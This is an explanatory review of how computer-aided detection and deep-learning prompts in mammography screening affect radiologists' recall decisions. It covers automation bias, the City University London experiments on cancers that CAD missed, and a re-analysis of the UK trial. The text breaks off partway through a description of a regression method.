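# Reader errors caused by incorrect prompts in mammography, from computer-aided detection to deep learning

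## How mammograms are read and where software prompts come in

Breast screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women with no known disease, every two years in Sweden and every three in the UK, to find cancers early. Since 1998 clinics have been able to buy software that analyses these X-ray images, or mammograms, and marks suspicious areas for the person reading them. The software leaves some cancers unmarked and marks many harmless areas, which can lead readers to misjudge mammograms they would have read correctly alone. Researchers have measured this effect since the early 2000s, when a group at City University London found that readers using such software missed cancers that similar readers detected without it. The older products, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), mark areas and leave the reader to judge them. Newer AI systems use deep learning (neural networks trained on large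 collections of mammograms) and also rate the areas they mark.

### Reading, recall and interval cancers

A standard screening mammogram consists of four images, one of each breast from above (craniocaudal) and one of each at an angle from the side (mediolateral oblique). The reader is usually a radiologist, but in the UK is sometimes a trained radiographer or a breast clinician. Readers look for masses, calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and subtler signs, such as distorted tissue or a difference between the two breasts. They then decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most women are not recalled. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) puts the typical share of women with cancer at 0.5% in European programmes that screen every two years.

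In the United States, one reader normally decides alone. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram, but they settle disagreements differently. At the centre described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study also known as GEMINI, a third reader makes the final decision. In Stockholm, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), two radiologists discuss any mammogram that either reader finds suspicious. A second reader can catch a cancer that the first dismissed because of a software error, so an experiment on single readers measures the harm before any such correction.

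*Breast screening programme publishes new interval cancer guidance* (PHE Screening, 2017), from the English public health agency, defines interval cancers as those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled appointment. Many of them were not visible at the time of screening, but reviews cited in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) found some abnormality on the earlier mammogram in 16% to 27% of interval cancers.

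Readers miss visible cancers either because they overlook the signs or because the signs look benign. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD product, it estimated that American screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found, and that each reason accounted for about half of the misses (FDA, 1998). The designers of CAD aimed to reduce the first kind of miss by marking areas the reader might have skipped. They did not intend the marks to settle whether an area the reader had already seen was malignant.

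### Sensitivity, specificity and the recall threshold

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 50 of them have cancer. A reader who recalls 40 of the 50 has a sensitivity of 80%. If the reader also recalls 300 of the 9,950 women without cancer, the reader correctly clears the other 9,650 and has a specificity of 97%.

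If this reader becomes more cautious and recalls women on slighter signs, the reader might catch 44 of the 50 cancers and recall 600 women without cancer. Sensitivity rises to 88% and specificity falls to 94%, although the reader is no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The reader has lowered the recall threshold, which is how suspicious a mammogram must look before the reader recalls the woman. This finds four more cancers but adds 300 false alarms. Similarly, when sensitivity drops among readers who use software, they may be overlooking more cancers or they may have become less willing to recall women. Specificity helps to tell these apart, since it should rise if readers have become less willing to recall.

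Sensitivity and specificity also describe the software, but Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, define them slightly differently for this use. The software's sensitivity is the share of cancers it marks in the right place, and its specificity is the share of cancer-free mammograms on which it places no mark.

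### BI-RADS categories

Many radiologists rate their suspicion of cancer using the categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists a likelihood of cancer and a next step for each category.

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
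| 0 | Incomplete | not applicable | Recall for more images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 | Negative | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up, typically after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | 2% to under 95% | Tissue sample |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Tissue sample |
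| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | not applicable | Treatment |

Category 4 covers a wide range of cancer probabilities, so the ACR splits it into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C (above 50%). The difference between categories 1 and 2 changes nothing for the woman, but the difference between 3 and 4 determines whether she waits or has a needle biopsy.

Other scales resemble BI-RADS, but their scores have different meanings. According to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, readers in Norway score each breast from 1 to 5, and a 3 means intermediate suspicion, whereas a BI-RADS 3 means a probably benign finding.

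### What the reader sees on the screen

Most of the early British work used the ImageChecker M1000, a CAD product from the American company R2 Technology. It scanned the X-ray film with a laser, searched the digital copy for suspicious patterns and displayed a small version of the mammogram with marks, or prompts, on it. Asterisks marked possible masses and triangles marked possible calcifications. Alberdi and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that found a sensitivity of around 90% and an average of 2.06 prompts per case. Basic prompts carried no rating, but some early versions circled the prompts that the software rated more likely to be malignant, and the later version that Gilbert and colleagues used drew larger prompts where the evidence of abnormality was stronger.

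Nearly all of these prompts are false alarms. Gilbert and colleagues found at least one on 64% of cancer-free mammograms. Among the 10,000 women in the example above, that would mean roughly 6,400 marked mammograms without cancer and at most 50 with cancer. A reader would therefore have to dismiss the marks on more than 99 of every 100 marked mammograms. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, ten American radiologists read 1,832 screening mammograms with CAD. Only 22% of the mammograms had no marks, and one had 17 marks.

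Deep-learning systems put more on the screen. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used Insight MMG, from the Korean company Lunit, which gives suspicious locations an abnormality score from 0 to 100. It shows a prompt only where the score is at least 10, and the highest score in the four images becomes the score for the whole examination. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* describes an earlier version that displayed "low" for scores below 10. The version that the FDA cleared in April 2026 marks suspicious areas with a heatmap, a coloured or grey overlay, and gives each breast a score (FDA, 2026). Other makers use different scales; Transpara, from ScreenPoint Medical, rates the whole examination from 1 to 10.

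The cut-off for displaying a mark can differ from the cut-off for calling an examination positive. In Lunit's own test on 2,412 American mammograms, a cut-off of 10 gave a sensitivity and a specificity of about 82% each. In Stockholm, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted an examination as positive only at a score of 40 or above, a cut-off chosen to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. A region scoring 25 was therefore marked on the Stockholm readers' screens in an examination that the system classed as negative.

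Software can also suggest a rating for the reader to consider. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment in Cologne in which radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from a new AI product. A score or category gives an assessment even where basic CAD would leave no mark. If a reader notices a faint mass, the absence of an asterisk means only that the software did not mark it, whereas a suggested category 2 is an explicit opinion that the breast has no suspicious findings.

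### Before, during or instead of the reader's own look

In the original procedure for CAD, the radiologist read the mammogram first, then switched on the software and went back to the marked areas to look for anything missed. Prompts were supposed to add recalls, never to remove them. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, quotes a warning on the product's label that a missing mark should not dissuade the user from following up a finding.

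In concurrent reading, the marks and scores are available from the start, so the reader may never form an independent opinion. Which procedure is used depends on the clinic or experimenter as much as on the product. The FDA cleared Lunit's system for physicians to view after their initial read, whereas the Stockholm study used an earlier version concurrently. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, lists this timing among the factors that can change a reader's performance, along with the number of marks, their shape and their distance from the abnormality.

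In a third arrangement, the software acts as a reader. It replaces one of the two humans in double reading, or adds a vote to theirs, and people settle the disagreements. If the human readers form their opinions without seeing its output, it can influence only the discussion afterwards. In the GEMINI study, the three regular readers saw nothing from the AI. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the case for recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed it with the AI's regions displayed. The panel saw only cases the AI had flagged, so it could be misled by a false alarm but not by a cancer the AI had missed.

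Software can also sort mammograms before anyone reads them. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, examinations with a Transpara score of 10 went to two readers and all others to one. After this sorting, readers looked at the images first without marks and then with them, where marks were available, as Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

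### How the software can be wrong

The software can be right or wrong about mammograms with cancer and mammograms without it, which gives four possible outcomes. Alberdi and colleagues divide one of these, the missed cancer, into two types.

| Mammogram | Software output | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | A mark on the cancer, with or without marks elsewhere | True positive |
| Cancer | No marks at all ("unmarked") | False negative |
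| Cancer | Marks, but only in other areas ("incorrectly marked") | False negative |
| No cancer | One or more marks | False positive |
| No cancer | No marks | True negative |

Both forms of false-negative prompting leave the cancer unmarked. In one, the mammogram has no marks at all and looks like one that the software has cleared. In the other, the software marks the wrong place, which at least sends the reader back to the images. The reader may then find the cancer, or may recall the woman because of a harmless spot. A study that records only "recall" or "no recall" counts a recall for a harmless spot as a success, even though the reader made the right decision for the wrong reason.

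When software gives graded scores, whether it is right or wrong depends on the cut-off. A cancer with a score of 30 counts as found if the cut-off is 10 and as missed if it is 40, even though the reader sees the same mark and number in both cases.

### Automation bias: errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own reading of the evidence. The term comes from aviation, where Mosier and colleagues introduced it in 1998 after watching pilots in a simulated flight. They separated two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as not recalling a woman with cancer because the software left the cancer unmarked. Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the AI has found nothing, signs the report quickly and misses a small mass with spiky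 edges. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false-positive prompt.

The division between errors of omission and commission suits marks better than ratings. If an AI system labels a cancer as category 2 and the reader agrees, the reader has made an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion, but the cancer is missed, as in an error of omission.

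Later laboratory studies with students, reviewed in the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, showed the effect more starkly. Many students followed an automated aid even when their other instruments contradicted it, although they knew that the aid was imperfect and the instruments were completely reliable. Mammogram readers have no such instruments, and the images they rely on are often ambiguous, so it is less obviously foolish for them to give some weight to a computer's second opinion.

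A single case can almost never prove automation bias, because readers also miss cancers without software, and the cancers that software misses tend to be hard for people too. To show that a missing prompt caused the errors, an experimenter has to know how often readers recall the same cancers unaided. The handbook chapter uses this comparison to define automation bias, which is present when people make more errors with the device than on the same task without it.

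### Why experimenters use enriched test sets

Readers in a clinic rarely see a cancer that the software has missed. The British readers in Gilbert and colleagues' study read more than 5,000 mammograms a year on average. At a cancer rate of 0.5%, a reader with that workload sees about 25 cancers a year, and software with 90% sensitivity misses two or three of them. The reader would need about eight years to see 20 cancers missed by the software, the number that the City University London group put into one set of 60 mammograms.

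This is why nearly all the experiments use enriched test sets, which contain far more cancers, or far more software errors, than screening would. The FDA accepts this reasoning in its guidance, noting that a trial under clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the trial would need an excessive number of patients. Adding cancers alone may not be enough. In a British trial of CAD, 60 of the 180 cases were cancers, and CAD had missed only about 16 of them. That was too few for the analysis Alberdi and colleagues wanted to do, so they also had to select cases where the software had failed.

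Radiologists read differently when a test set is enriched with cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 758 mammograms from Stockholm's screening archive, half of them from women with cancer. The original screening, with two readers and a consensus discussion, had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. When three radiologists read the same images as a test set, without AI, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally lowered their recall threshold. That probably explains a large part of the difference, but the test readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which alone could have caused more false alarms.

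Extra software errors may distort behaviour in the other direction. People's trust in an automated aid tends to drop sharply once they notice its mistakes, so readers who see many bad prompts may start to ignore them. The experiment would then understate how much a rare error misleads a reader who trusts the system. For both reasons, comparing aided and unaided reading of the same enriched set is more informative than either percentage alone, and neither percentage is an estimate of how many cancers a screening programme misses.

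## The City University London experiment on cancers that CAD missed

Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked at City University London's Centre for Software Reliability, where researchers predict how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail. With the psychologist Peter Ayton, they wanted to treat a reader and a CAD product as two parts of one system, rather than to show that CAD harms readers. For that they needed to know how likely a reader is to miss a cancer that CAD has missed.

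### Reader and software as one system

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, rejected a model in which CAD can add detections but never take one away. In this model, the reader and the software search a mammogram independently, and the reader then judges everything either of them has found. The model holds only if readers search and judge exactly as they would without the software, which they thought was not guaranteed.

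Their replacement makes no assumption about how the software influences the reader. It covers only women with cancer and splits the reader's misses according to what CAD did (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(reader misses) = P(CAD marks) × P(reader misses | CAD marks) + P(CAD misses) × P(reader misses | CAD misses)

The difference between readers' miss rates with and without a correct prompt matters to anyone trying to improve the software. Strigini and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which nine cancers in ten are easy to detect. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that CAD marks and 18% of those it misses, compared with 40% and 90% for the difficult cancers. Overall, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. If engineers cut CAD's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their original number, the overall rate falls only to 18.7%, because readers did almost as well on those cancers without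 a correct prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the overall rate to 17.1%, although those cancers are far rarer.

Strigini and colleagues pointed out that a large difference between the two probabilities does not prove that CAD influenced readers, because the cancers that CAD misses tend to be hard for people to detect too.

The UK trial, in which CAD had made no significant difference to the sensitivity or specificity of 50 readers, could provide little real data on how readers respond when CAD misses a cancer. CAD had missed few of the trial's cancers, and each set of 60 mammograms contained only one or two cancers with no marks at all. The group therefore ran a new experiment, called Study 1.

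### Study 1: twenty cancers that CAD had missed

R2 Technology, the maker of the ImageChecker, supplied 60 cases from the collection it used to train its software. Thirty of the women had cancer. CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 10 of these 30 cases, marked only other areas in 11 and marked nothing in 9. The set therefore contained 20 cancers that CAD had missed, compared with about five in an average set of 60 in the trial.

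Alberdi and colleagues did not want the readers to notice CAD's poorer performance and lose trust in it, so they made the new set resemble those in the trial. They kept its size at 60 and included only five more cancers than the trial set with the most. CAD had correctly marked ten of the cancers, one below the trial's range, so that readers would see nearly as many good prompts as before. The software version was the same, and nobody told the readers that CAD would do worse.

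Adding unmarked cancers increased the number of mammograms with no marks, and this difference could not be hidden from readers. In the new set, 27 of the 60 mammograms had no marks, compared with between seven and 13 in the trial sets. The paper gives CAD's specificity on the new set as 27%, similar to the trial, but its table lists 18 of the 30 cancer-free mammograms as unmarked, which would make the specificity 60%. If the table is right, readers saw far fewer false prompts than they were used to.

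Twenty readers from three British screening centres took part, all of whom had also taken part in the trial. Each read all 60 cases once, in a random order, with the films on a standard viewer and the prompts on a paper printout of the digitised images. As in the trial, readers were told to look at the films in the normal way first, then at the prompts. They marked anything suspicious on the printout, graded it and chose one of four decisions, from "recall" through two "discuss" options to "no recall".

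On average, the readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, with individual rates ranging from 27% to 70%. In the trial, readers using CAD had averaged 76%. Readers did worst on the nine cancers that CAD had not marked. Seven of these were each recalled by at most two of the 20 readers, including two that nobody recalled.

The group had expected to estimate a probability for their model, but they could not interpret the result. CAD might have misled the readers, or the cancers might have been hard to see with or without it, which was quite likely in a set chosen to include cancers that CAD had missed.

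### Study 2: the same mammograms without CAD

To find out, Alberdi and colleagues showed the same 60 cases to 19 other readers without CAD. They chose new readers partly because few of the original ones were available and partly because the original readers might remember the images from Study 1. The new group recalled 68% of the women with cancer, with individual results between 50% and 87%. The 16-point difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

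The table gives the share of correct decisions for each type of case. A decision was correct if the reader recalled a woman with cancer or did not recall a woman without it. Readers in Study 2 saw no marks, so for them the categories describe only what CAD would have shown.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct with CAD (Study 1) | Correct without CAD (Study 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
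| Cancer, marked only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations were partly true. Readers without CAD recalled 90% of the cancers that CAD marks correctly but only 46% of those it leaves unmarked, so the unmarked cancers were much harder to detect. But readers with CAD recalled only 21% of the same unmarked cancers, and difficulty cannot explain that gap. The difference between the groups was highly significant for unmarked cancers and also significant for those where CAD marked somewhere else (p < 0.01). Marks in the wrong place harmed detection less than no marks, perhaps because they led readers to look at the films again.

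### Removing the cancers that nobody could see

Some of the 30 cancers may have been invisible. To check, the group showed six of the most senior readers from Study 2 where each cancer was and asked them how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to classify, and what share of readers would recall it. Their recall estimates correlated strongly (0.84) with the actual recalls in Study 2. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because they could look at their own earlier decisions, which were among those they were estimating.

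At least half of the judges thought that almost nobody would recall seven of the cancers. For five of these, two or more judges could not see the cancer even with a magnifying glass. Alberdi and colleagues kept one of the seven, which some judges had called visible but difficult, and set aside the other six as probably invisible on a mammogram. CAD had left four of those six unmarked and marked the wrong place in the other two.

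On the remaining 24 cancers, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without. It was 33% with CAD and 54% without for unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% for those where the marks were elsewhere. All three differences remained statistically significant. These figures are better, though the unmarked group now includes only five cancers.

The published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled the four unmarked cases among the six discarded ones about 36% of the time, and readers with CAD about 6%. Without CAD, readers recalled only 12% of the women whose mammograms were unmarked and free of cancer. If the four cancers were truly invisible, it is hard to see why readers recalled these women three times as often. Perhaps the judges underestimated how visible the cancers were, or perhaps something harmless elsewhere in the breast looked suspicious and the readers were right by accident.

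The scoring cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Such accidents are not rare. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) re-examined the readers' notes from the UK trial and found that 13.5% of recalls for the less obvious cancers were based on a feature other than the cancer. Excluding the six cases therefore removes the part of the original 16-point difference that is hardest to interpret.

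### What the readers noticed

After Study 1, the group asked the 20 readers to compare the new set with those in the trial, and ten replied. Eight thought the new set had no more cancers than the trial sets, and eight thought its cases were no harder. Four thought CAD had missed the usual proportion of cancers, although it had missed two-thirds, roughly double the usual proportion. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

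Ten replies are too few to show reliably how common such impressions were, but they do show that experienced readers can think CAD did well after reading a set in which it missed two-thirds of the cancers. This can happen because readers who don't know the diagnosis discover a CAD miss only by finding the cancer themselves. If they overlook it too, the case looks like a healthy breast that the software correctly left unmarked. Software that places fewer false marks also seems better to readers.

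### Two explanations for the missed cancers

Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways in which a missing prompt could lead a reader to miss a cancer. In the first, the reader sees no marks, assumes that the mammogram is probably normal and stops searching early, without ever looking directly at the cancer. Aviation researchers usually explain omission errors this way, attributing them to reduced vigilance.

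In the second, the reader finds the sign but is unsure about it. The printout shows no mark there, so the reader decides that the sign is harmless and does not recall the woman. The reader has used CAD to judge a sign they had already found.

If readers cut their search short, making them finish it before they see any prompts should help. It would do little for readers who find the sign and then dismiss it.

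Recall decisions alone cannot show which of the two happened, because both end in "no recall". The group later leaned towards reinterpretation. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, called a shortened search plausible but reported no evidence of it in the trial or the two studies. They had some direct observations of reinterpretation from colleagues who watched readers at work, in the trial and in everyday screening, and heard them use prompts to settle doubtful cases. One reader said of a marked area that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others treated the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. These observations show that readers use CAD this way, but not how often this leads them to miss a cancer. Eye-movement recordings can test for a shortened search more directly. The trade site Diagnostic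 Imaging (2026) describes a Nottingham experiment in which radiologists fixated on the images slightly less often when the AI had missed the cancer.

In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues later described a third possibility. A reader looks at a borderline mammogram knowing that the prompts are still to come. Without CAD, this reader would recall the woman to be safe. With CAD, the reader provisionally decides against recall and waits to see whether a prompt appears. If CAD has missed the cancer, no prompt appears, the decision stands and the woman is not recalled. The reader has still followed the instructions, having never changed a "recall" to a "no recall".

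Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argued in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that calling all this complacency blames the user for what may be a property of the tool. For instance, checking many false prompts takes time and concentration, and can leave a reader with less of both for the rest of the image, even if the reader does not trust the software at all.

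### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two groups read the same images, so neither the high proportion of cancers nor their difficulty can explain why one group did worse. The main weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random. They could not have done so, because they only thought of Study 2 after seeing the results of Study 1.

The readers' professions differed too. Study 1 had 12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician, while Study 2 had six radiologists, seven radiographers and six breast clinicians. The UK trial's designers had classed radiologists as the more highly qualified readers. On qualifications alone, the Study 1 readers, who had CAD, should have done better, so this imbalance does not obviously explain the result. But professions may also differ in how readily they recall women, which could have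 shifted the result in either direction. All the readers in Study 1 had taken part in the trial, compared with 11 of the 19 in Study 2.

The forms for recording findings also differed. Readers with CAD marked their findings on a printout of the mammogram, and readers without it used a plain diagram of the breasts. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the prompts and the printout. The difference in forms alone seems unlikely to have lowered sensitivity by 12 points, but nobody tested this.

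A more serious objection comes from the first row of the table. Readers with CAD recalled 81% of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, while readers without it recalled 90%, although a correct prompt should not make a cancer harder to find. The difference was not statistically significant and may be chance. But readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every type in the table, with and without cancer, as one would expect if they simply had a higher recall threshold.

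The specificity results support this reading. Alberdi and colleagues report specificity of 90% with CAD and 86% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. These totals do not quite match the paper's figures for each category, which average about 93% and 88%, but in both sets of figures the readers with CAD raised fewer false alarms. The improvement was significant for unmarked mammograms without cancer, so relying on the absence of prompts had a benefit as well as a drawback.

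By a rough calculation, a higher threshold could account for anything from about half to all of the difference in sensitivity between readers with and without CAD on the 24 visible cancers. The calculation assumes that readers' levels of suspicion follow one bell curve for women with cancer and another, equally wide, for women without it. Raising the threshold of the readers without CAD until their specificity equals that of the readers with CAD lowers their sensitivity from 73% to 66% if one uses the paper's overall specificity figures, and to 61% if one uses the category averages. The readers with CAD scored 61%. For the unmarked cancers, the same calculation gives between 41% and 46%, but readers with CAD recalled only 33%, which suggests that missing prompts did some harm beyond the effect of a higher threshold.

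A higher threshold does not rule out an effect of CAD either. The two groups of readers may simply have had different habits. Equally, readers may have held back because they expected the software to prompt them, which is the third mechanism above. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because each group was tested in only one condition.

The UK trial offers a check because the same readers read every mammogram with and without CAD. Alberdi and colleagues report that when CAD had missed a cancer, readers missed it 59% of the time with CAD and 57% without, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against a large general effect. It is weaker evidence about mammograms with no marks at all, because most of the cancers CAD missed in the trial were on mammograms it had marked elsewhere, and Studies 1 and 2 found a smaller effect for that type of miss.

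The group's own formula shows why the 52% and 68% cannot be applied to a clinic. If software correctly marks 90 of 100 cancers, it misses ten. In the two studies, CAD lowered readers' sensitivity by about 18 points for the cancers it had missed, which would mean roughly two extra misses among those ten. Sensitivity fell by nine points for the correctly marked cancers, which would mean about eight extra misses among the 90. At face value, most of the harm in a clinic would therefore come from cancers that CAD had marked correctly, but of the three types of cancer, this was the only one for which the difference was not significant. The experiment is much better evidence that missing prompts can mislead experienced readers than of how many cancers readers would miss because of CAD.

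### When relying on a missing prompt is reasonable

The manufacturer told readers on the label to ignore the absence of prompts, but Alberdi and colleagues were not sure that the readers should have done so. With so many false marks, a mark gives the reader very little information. A mammogram with no marks is less common and may be more informative.

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 50 have cancer and CAD marks about 6,400 of the mammograms without cancer. If CAD also marks 45 of the cancers and leaves the other five mammograms with no marks at all, about one marked mammogram in 140 shows cancer, compared with one in 720 of the roughly 3,600 unmarked ones. The chance of cancer before seeing CAD's output is one in 200, so a mark raises it a little, and the absence of marks cuts it to less than a third of that.

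A reader who has used CAD for a while will learn this from experience. In the conference abstract *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) called relying on the absence of prompts arguably "a rational strategy" for normal cases, because mammograms without prompts are nearly always normal. Research on warning systems in other fields also suggests that the benefits of not acting when no alarm sounds can outweigh the harm of sometimes missing a real danger.

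In Study 1 the strategy failed because the researchers had raised the proportion of cancers among the unmarked mammograms without telling the readers. Nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. The strategy had served the readers well before, but the researchers had designed this set to make it fail. The experiment is therefore good evidence that readers use the strategy, but it can't reliably be used to estimate how often doing so is a mistake.

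However, the rule has a weakness that does not depend on the artificial test set. One in 720 is an average over all unmarked mammograms, most of which show nothing suspicious, so it does not apply to a mammogram on which a reader has noticed a faint sign. In Study 2, the cancers that CAD left unmarked tended to be ones that people also found hard. The absence of a mark is therefore least reassuring for faint and ambiguous signs, which is where a reader is most tempted to rely on it.

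Alberdi and colleagues doubted that telling readers to disregard missing prompts would work, because doing so may be psychologically impossible. It is also bad advice where a missing prompt is informative. They preferred to look for a rule of thumb that would help readers give the absence of a prompt roughly the right weight. They also suggested adding fictitious cases with CAD errors to readers' normal work, rarely, but often enough to remind them of the kinds of cancer the software misses.

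## The UK trial re-analysed: easy cancers, hard cancers and strong readers

The UK trial that preceded Studies 1 and 2 tested each reader both with and without CAD, which avoided the main weakness of those studies. It found no significant difference on average. The City University London group obtained the raw data and argued, in a series of papers up to 2013, that CAD had helped some readers and harmed others, which was not visible in the average.

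### The trial and its average result

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial, which was meant to establish whether CAD was worth introducing in British breast screening. Between January 2001 and July 2002, 50 readers from five screening centres took part (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians). They read 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Screening had detected 40 of these. The other 20 were interval cancers that the original readers had missed, and experts who later reviewed the films judged that the readers should have found them.

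All the readers had training in CAD. The researchers randomised the order of the sessions separately for each reader so that practice would not favour either condition. Readers had a paper printout of the digitised films in both conditions, with prompts only in the CAD sessions, so having a printout cannot explain a difference between the conditions, though it might in Studies 1 and 2.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly with CAD. According to the error rates Alberdi and colleagues published in 2005, readers recalled 75.3% of the cancers without CAD and 75.8% with it. Specificity was 81.7% without CAD and 81.8% with it.

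Taylor and colleagues also ran a second experiment that gave CAD a better chance of helping. A reader had previously missed each of its 44 cancers, and the researchers gave preference to those that CAD had marked. With CAD, the sensitivity of the 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the results were disappointing because CAD placed too many false marks and was poor at finding subtle cancers, and because its marks could not help a reader decide whether a sign was malignant.

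### Readers changed their decisions in both directions

Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions on the same case with and without CAD, to check whether the average change was almost zero because readers had ignored CAD. For the cancers, they had 2,988 such pairs of decisions. In 220 pairs the reader recalled the woman with CAD but not without it, and in 202 the reader did the opposite. The net gain was 18 decisions, or 0.6% of the total.

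Many of these changes may have nothing to do with CAD, because readers sometimes judge the same image differently the second time. The trial had no repeat session without CAD to measure how often that happens. But if CAD had no influence, the changes should not depend on whether its output was right.

| Mammogram | CAD output | Decision better with CAD | Decision worse with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
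| Cancer | Correctly marked | 147 | 113 |
| Cancer | Unmarked or marked only elsewhere | 73 | 89 |
| No cancer | Unmarked | 103 | 42 |
| No cancer | Marked | 443 | 495 |

Readers' decisions more often improved when CAD was right and more often got worse when it was wrong. This pattern was statistically significant for cancers (p = 0.027) and far stronger for mammograms without cancer (p < 0.000001).

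The clearest effect was on the cancer-free mammograms CAD left unmarked. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these women without CAD and 9.7% with it. A general reluctance to recall cannot easily explain this, because false recalls did not fall on the cancer-free mammograms that had marks (18.9% without CAD and 20.0% with it). Readers seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance, as they did in Study 1.

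The evidence is weaker for cancers. With CAD, readers' miss rate fell from 14.0% to 12.4% for cancers that CAD marked correctly and rose slightly for cancers that CAD missed. Neither change was significant by itself. The p-value of 0.027 supports only the narrower claim that readers' decisions changed differently for the two groups.

### Cancers that are hard for both readers and CAD

There was also a limit on how much CAD could help, because it was most reliable on the cancers that readers were least likely to miss. Without prompts, readers missed 57% of the cancers that CAD failed to mark and only 14% of those it marked correctly. CAD marked 36 of the 40 cancers that screening had detected, but only nine of the 20 that screening had missed.

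Readers without CAD missed 24.7% of cancers, and CAD missed 25%. If their misses were unrelated, a reader and CAD would both miss a cancer about 6% of the time, but in the trial this happened 14% of the time. Alberdi and colleagues therefore suggested tuning CAD to find more of the cancers that readers tend to miss. This kind of improvement helped most in the hypothetical example by Strigini and colleagues.

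Even so, CAD could have helped much more than it did. Without it, readers missed a cancer 741 times, and in 314 of these instances CAD had marked the cancer correctly. If readers had acted on all of those marks and still found every cancer they found without CAD, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. With the marks, however, they still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times. Readers evidently found it hard to tell the correct marks from the many false ones. That may also be why sensitivity rose by only three points in Taylor and colleagues' second experiment, where the cancers were chosen to suit CAD.

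### Difficulty and ability

Taylor and colleagues had looked for a difference in how CAD affected able and less able readers, and found no evidence of one. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, considered the reader's ability and the cancer's difficulty together.

In the re-analysis, the difficulty of a cancer, *d*, was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero, because all 50 readers recalled them. The average difficulty was 0.24.

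The re-analysis measured a reader's discriminating ability, *s*, as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, using only the readings without CAD. A reader who recalls women with and without cancer equally often scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% scores 0.77. The readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76 and averaged 0.57.

Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other quantities. They fitted one equation to the decisions made without CAD and another to those made with it. Each equation gives the probability that a reader of ability *s* recalls a woman whose cancer has difficulty *d*. They did not fix the form of the equations in advance. A stepwise procedure added and removed terms, such as the square of the difficulty or its product with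 ability, and kept those that improved the fit enough to justify a more complicated equation. The effect of CAD is the difference between the two probabilities:

effect of CAD = P(recall with CAD | *d*, *s*) − P(recall without CAD | *d*, *s*)

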